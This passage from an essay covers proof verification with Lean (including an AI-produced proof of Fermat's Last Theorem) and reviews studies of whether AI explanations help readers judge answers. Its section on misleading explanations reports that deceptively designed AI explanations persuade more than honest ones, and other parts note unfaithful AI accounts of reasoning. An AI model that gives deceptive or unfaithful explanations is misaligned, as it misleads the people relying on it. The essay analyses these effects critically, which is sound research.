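Unlike the other two theorems, this one had no accepted human proof. Anthropic's proof came with a version that Lean had checked, so mathematicians had a strong reason to believe the theorem before they had time to study the argument.

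### Discovery and justification

Philosophers have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from the grounds for accepting it. They usually trace the distinction to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that a dream about a snake biting its tail gave him the idea that benzene molecules are rings. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure.

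Claude's notes from the Fermat project are untidy. On the eighth day, an agent trying to recall the class number of an algebra wrote that it was 1, noticed that this did not fit a formula, said there was one relevant curve, then two, and settled on 2. On the last day, an agent withdrew its approval of a lemma because its argument had cancelled a term on the wrong side. Anthropic printed these passages, but they give no reason to doubt the theorem, because the kernel never used them. Researchers can decide whether an agent's proof is valid without knowing whether its chain of thought is faithful.

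In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi argues that scientists may use opaque AI systems to generate ideas but should not use them to test or confirm ideas. His reason is that nobody can explain how such a system reached its output, so the output has no justification until scientists provide one using transparent methods.

Computational reliabilists would reject his claim that opacity rules out justification, but a checked proof mostly satisfies his rule anyway. The opaque model finds the proof, and an ordinary program whose code people can read checks whether it is valid. Someone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because of that check is not relying on Claude's assurance that it is true.

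AI has crossed Mizrahi's line in two places, though. Claude wrote con-leche, but the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so this is fairly harmless. AI agents also wrote the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. Until a person reads those definitions, anyone who relies on the theorem is partly trusting an AI system about what the theorem states. A few experts could read the 5,600 lines, a far smaller job than reading 43 million.

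Mizrahi also wants scientific methods to be understandable to other researchers. A proof of 13 million lines is opaque in Humphreys's sense, because no human could follow every step. But each step is simple, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the whole check. Buzzard's first attempt ran out of memory, and he succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

### The four-colour theorem

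Mathematicians first argued about proofs that rely on computers in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to well over a thousand configurations and had a computer test each one. This took more than a thousand hours of computer time, which was too much work for anyone to repeat by hand.

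In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem as a proof changes what a proof is. Traditionally, a mathematician can survey a proof, meaning that she can read all of it and see that it works. With this proof, she has to trust the report of an experiment, namely that a machine running a certain program gave a certain result. Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical. He imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept whatever their greatest genius, Simon, says he has verified, even when the proof is too long for anyone else to read. People who trust a computer are in a similar position, except that they have empirical evidence that computers are reliable.

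Tyler Burge (1998) disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. A priori knowledge is knowledge whose justification does not rest on sense experience. Burge separates what a person needs in order to reach a belief from what justifies it. Someone who works through a long proof has to see the page and remember earlier lines, but none of the proof's premises are about her eyes or memory. He thinks something similar holds when she accepts a result from another person or from a computer. Unless she has reason to doubt it, she is entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, because its intelligibility is a sign that reason lies behind it. This entitlement can be a priori even though it is fallible, and she can have it without being able to defend it.

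Tymoczko's argument fits the proofs of 2026 even better than the one he wrote about, since Appel and Haken's readers could at least study the part people had written. But much human mathematics fails his test too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field and trusted the authors and other readers. Very few people can have surveyed all 15,000 pages of the classification. Those who believed it relied on evidence that mathematicians are reliable, and the list of errors shows that the kernel is more reliable than mathematicians are.

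Burge's entitlement no longer holds when there is reason for doubt, and anyone who has heard of the false Collatz disproof has such a reason. To remove the doubt, they need to know which version of the kernel ran and whether a second checker agreed, and these are empirical facts. Burge could reply that these facts only remove the doubt, while the original entitlement still justifies the belief. That position is coherent, but it requires the same checks as Tymoczko's.

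The entitlement also covers only what she understands. The kernel checks a proof of a statement in Lean, so if she understands only the English version, she needs a further reason to think that the two agree. Someone has to compare them whichever side of the philosophers' dispute is right.

### Proving a theorem and explaining it

A proof shows that a theorem is true, but it may not show why. Suppose again that a shop worker stacks cans in a triangle with n rows. One way to prove that there are n(n + 1)/2 cans is by induction. The formula is right for one row. If it is right for n rows, then adding a row of n + 1 cans gives

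n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

which is the formula for n + 1 rows. The other way is to put a second, identical stack upside down beside the first. Each of the n rows now contains n + 1 cans, so there are n(n + 1) cans altogether and half as many in one stack.

Lean would accept either proof, suitably written, and the two are equally good reasons to believe the formula. The second also explains where the n + 1 and the division by 2 come from, while the first can be used only by someone who has already guessed the formula. The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally do not explain what they prove.

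People can also check a proof without understanding it. Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he had none. He didn't really understand the result until years later, after he and Sophie Laplante had written a different proof of it. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a team that verified and simplified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

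Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem explains very little. Claude called it "not readable as mathematics" in an assessment that Anthropic published. The files have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements also appear word for word in another file. Anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true can read accounts of Wiles's argument instead.

For new theorems, the explanation usually comes from a paper written alongside the Lean code, and a successful check of the code does not show that the paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make this point about OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, they show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system may change the argument to produce code that the kernel accepts. Their classification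 shows that this can happen even when the theorem is true and the written argument is broken, because the Lean proof avoids the flaw.

The Lean proof still establishes whatever it states. The written proof is an unfaithful account of it, just as Claude's description of carrying the 1 was an unfaithful account of how it added. Claude's description was still a valid argument that the answer was 95, but a written proof that differs from the checked one may be invalid, so a reader has to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that translations of ordinary papers are usually bad.

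### What authors should be able to explain

Fortnow wrote in 2022 that he dreamt of an AI system that could take one of his papers, fill in the details and verify the proof. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (4 November 2026), he said he had failed to imagine that within five years such systems would find the proofs themselves. He still expected the P versus NP question to need new techniques that AI would not come up with on its own. Three weeks later, writing about VP ≠ VNP, he again thought P versus NP was far out of reach for both people and machines.

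Once a model can supply both the proof and the check, a correct paper is little evidence that its authors understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has new rules for 2027 that require authors to explain their work. A good explanation can show that an author understands a proof, but it is poor evidence that the proof is correct. Fortnow's adviser would have learnt more from such an explanation than from a Lean file, but the file is more useful to a reader who only wants to rely on the theorem.

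## Readers: when an explanation makes a belief better founded

Most answers from AI systems don come with a proof that software can check, such as a Lean file. The reader usually gets a paragraph of reasons and has to decide how strongly to believe the answer. The paragraph may give her a better reason to believe it, or it may only make her more confident.

### Trusting a source and following an argument

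Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether 8,051 is a prime number, and it answers that it is not, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The reason lets her check the answer by doing the multiplication herself, whereas a bare answer would have left her to rely on how often the chatbot is right about such questions. Once she has done so, her belief would be just as well founded if the chatbot were usually wrong about primes.

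She then asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her lithium tablets. The chatbot advises against it, explaining that ibuprofen makes the kidneys remove lithium more slowly. She knows nothing about kidneys, so she still has to take both the answer and the reason on trust. If she is justified in believing the answer, it is because the chatbot, or whatever it draws on, has a good record on questions about medicines.

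The explanation still gives her something specific to ask a pharmacist, and she can check whether it fits her own case. If it had mentioned warfarin, she would know that the chatbot had mistaken her medicine for another. Similarly, a doctor could see from MYCIN's rules that it had wrongly concluded that a patient was not on steroids. If she can't check any of the explanation, it supports the answer only if explanations like it accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

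Many explanations fall between these two cases. A model asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil might answer no, because Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people. Any reader can see that this is about half, but most have to trust the two figures. They are now trusting the premises instead of the conclusion, which is an improvement if the premises are easier to look up.

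In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked which experts a layperson should trust. Philosophers have since proposed signs that a layperson can use, but a sceptic can reply that interpreting them properly takes expertise. A measured track record avoids much of this difficulty because someone else can measure it.

### An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and its explanations sound equally good when it is wrong. Let s be the probability that an explanation sounds convincing, which is the same for right and wrong answers. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the answer is right, given a convincing explanation, is

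0.8s / (0.8s + 0.2s) = 0.8

If an explanation gives a listener no new grounds for a belief but raises her confidence in it from 80 to 95 per cent, her belief is less well founded than it was before.

Now suppose she finds a flaw in half of the explanations for wrong answers and in none of the explanations for right ones. Of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and she catches 10 of the wrong ones. Of the remaining 90, 80 are right, so an answer that passes her check has about an 89 per cent chance of being right. An answer that fails is certainly wrong. She is twice as likely to find no flaw when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so Heckerman's likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds that the answer is right rise from 4:1 to 8:1.

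Real readers also reject some good explanations. If the reader rejects a quarter of the 80 right answers for this reason, she accepts 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 86 per cent of the answers she accepts are right. But she rejects 20 right answers along with 10 wrong ones, so she judges 70 of the 100 correctly, whereas she would have judged 80 correctly by accepting everything. With an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, checking improves her judgements only if she rejects fewer than one in eight of the right answers.

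### Puzzles, law-school questions and stated probabilities

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well people spot a model's errors with different kinds of help. In their first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, which participants had to pick from eight options. They answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each step. The explanation was either a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected a neural network's score.

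Seeing the model's answer raised these participants' accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent but hardly changed their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8 per cent).

The second experiment compared kinds of support. One group of 20 people solved ten hard puzzles with no help. Four other groups of 20 saw a model's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four:

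- the answer alone
- the answer with a written explanation
- the answer with a heatmap
- the answer with the model's probability for each of the eight options

The third experiment used the first and last of these, along with written explanations by ChatGPT-5 and explanations by human experts. Its 80 participants each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the model was again right on six. In the table, a wrong answer counts as corrected if the participant rejected it and chose the right one.

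| Task and support | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

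On the puzzles, people with a fluent explanation corrected the model's errors in 13 of 80 answers (16.2 per cent), and people with probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent). Each group had only 20 people. The differences across conditions were not statistically significant in the paper's revised analysis (p = .055). The first version reported a highly significant difference, but its test statistic for corrections was identical to the one for accuracy, which suggests a mistake.

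Cohen and colleagues also changed their conclusion. They first presented a general paradox, in which fluent explanations make people rely on AI more without reliably improving their accuracy. They retitled the revised paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making: Different Strategies for Different Tasks*.

The puzzle comparison has another weakness, which a larger sample would not fix. The explanations came with Claude's answers and the probabilities with those of DCNet, a specialised network, and the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each condition. Claude's errors may therefore have been harder to notice. The probabilities also showed which option the network ranked second, as well as how sure it was. People who had no help got only 24.6 per cent of their puzzles right, so seeing the second choice could have been valuable.

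On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations did best on every measure, and their advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on corrections is weaker, because the paper again gives the same test statistic for both. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas someone solving a puzzle has to translate it back into shapes. The prompts may also have mattered, because Claude had to explain its best choice on the puzzles, while ChatGPT-5 had to comment on every LSAT option. ChatGPT-5's text could therefore help a reader see the merits of an answer it had not chosen.

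Probabilities were less useful on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong. A probability that is equally high in both cases doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, just as the adviser's equally good explanations don't.

Ferrario and colleagues discuss a stricter goal called complementarity, which a person and an AI system achieve when they do better together than either does alone. On the puzzles, the group with probabilities beat the model's 60 per cent by one answer in 200. The LSAT group with the model's explanations clearly beat the model, but nobody answered those questions unaided, so it is unclear whether that group also beat people working alone. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known. They treat the pair's track record as evidence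 that its next answer is reliable.

### Sources, contradictions and length

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

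| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The experiment deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, so people with no further information agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement when Theta was right and reduced it when Theta was wrong, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and invented ones might well have had the opposite effect.

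Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and limited to three questions, so people may have doubted those answers more for other reasons.

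Sources let a reader check the premises, and a contradiction shows that the reasoning has gone wrong, but extra length does neither. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Some responses, with a median length of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Others added a short or a long explanation. People were more confident in answers that came with longer explanations.

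Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrases. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 or better, so they contained information about errors that the explanations did not convey. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' scores improved. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, but the finding about length concerns readers as much as models.

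### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Studies disagree about whether explanations make readers' beliefs better founded. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with advice from an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The explanations were equally persuasive in both cases, and the students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

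Yet explanations improved the students' diagnoses overall, by about 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points. People who trust a good source too little will be right more often if something persuades them to follow it, but they will be right for a poor reason. The students might have gained as much from being told how often the system was right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, got a different result. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw the answers in a different form. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a reader's acceptance.

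| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces persuade people regardless of correctness. Their figures don't support the second claim, because people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same number of wrong ones. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation. With two-sided arguments, people accepted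 about seven fewer wrong answers per hundred than with no explanation, but the main text reports no significance tests. Showing both sides is sensible, but it still needs a larger trial.

If these rates held for the adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, an answer that a reader accepted after seeing both sides would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But an answer she rejected would still be right about 71 per cent of the time, so she would do better to accept every answer. Being suspicious is more useful in an experiment where half the answers are wrong than it is with a reliable adviser.

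Part of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the explanations were to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports an observation by Vasconcelos and her colleagues that, in earlier experiments where explanations had not helped, either the task was easy enough for people to do themselves or the explanation was as hard to understand as the task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, and an explanation can direct the reader to the relevant line. Kim's participants, however, could not work out Brazil's population by reasoning.

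### Misleading explanations

Explanations can also be designed to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans each rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements as true or false. Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation by GPT-3, and could revise their ratings. False verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with explanations, and these explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less credible, which agrees with Kim's finding about contradictions.

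The comparison with honest explanations calls for some caution, because one of the examples that Danry and colleagues print has its labels reversed. The explanation labelled deceptive, that a plane's "black box" is painted bright orange to make it easier to find, is true, and the one labelled honest, that it is painted matte black, is false. If other items had the same fault, some of the persuasive power that the researchers attribute to deception came from true explanations.

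An explanation can be harmful even when the answer is right. *Don't Be Fooled*, by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, reports a study in which 160 people worked with an AI system. Those who received wrong explanations for correct advice learned flawed methods. An engineer who accepts the story about cache misses along with a useful compiler setting may make the same kind of mistake when she tunes her next program by hand.

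### Giving reasons as taking on commitments

A reader who objects that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million is holding the writer to what follows from the text. The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks language depends on this practice. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes his view, to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and to understand an assertion is to track what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to make it. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

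*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France. She is also committed to France being a sovereign country and Paris being a city in France, and she cannot coherently deny either while keeping the claim.

This suggests why a person's explanation can be worth something even to a listener who cannot check it. Each reason the speaker gives is another point on which someone better informed could show her to be wrong and damage her credibility. If she were bluffing, she would usually be safer giving fewer details. A language model can produce a hundred extra words with very little computation, and it has no reputation of its own to protect. Readers who become more confident as its explanations get longer may be applying a habit that works fairly well with people.

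*Asymmetric Communication* holds that language models contribute text to communication without being participants in it, because they do not take on commitments or assess those of others. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to describe the resulting risk. When a speaker makes a stronger claim than they are entitled to, readers use it as a premise, and a model will never have to answer for the conclusions they draw.

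A less demanding idea of commitment might fit a model better. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the view that asserting something commits the speaker to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue, and suggests adapting notions like assertion so that they can apply to AI systems. Models can withdraw claims when users object, but Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models often changed their answers when someone challenged them or merely repeated the question. A speaker who withdraws true claims as readily as false ones is not honouring a commitment to the truth, and a listener can't use her standing by a claim as evidence that it is true. One could test a model by challenging its right and wrong answers equally hard and comparing how often it withdraws each.

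Even a model that passed this test would not meet the other half of Brandom's account, in which speakers can lose standing with the people who keep score of their claims. The organisation that uses the model can lose standing instead. For example, a lender that sends a refused applicant its reasons under Regulation B is answerable for them, even if a model drafted the letter.

None of this affects the woman who multiplied 83 by 97, because she doesn't need anyone to take responsibility for the answer. It does matter for her question about lithium. If a pharmacist gives her the same explanation as the chatbot, she is no better able to understand or check it, but the pharmacist could lose her licence for making it up.
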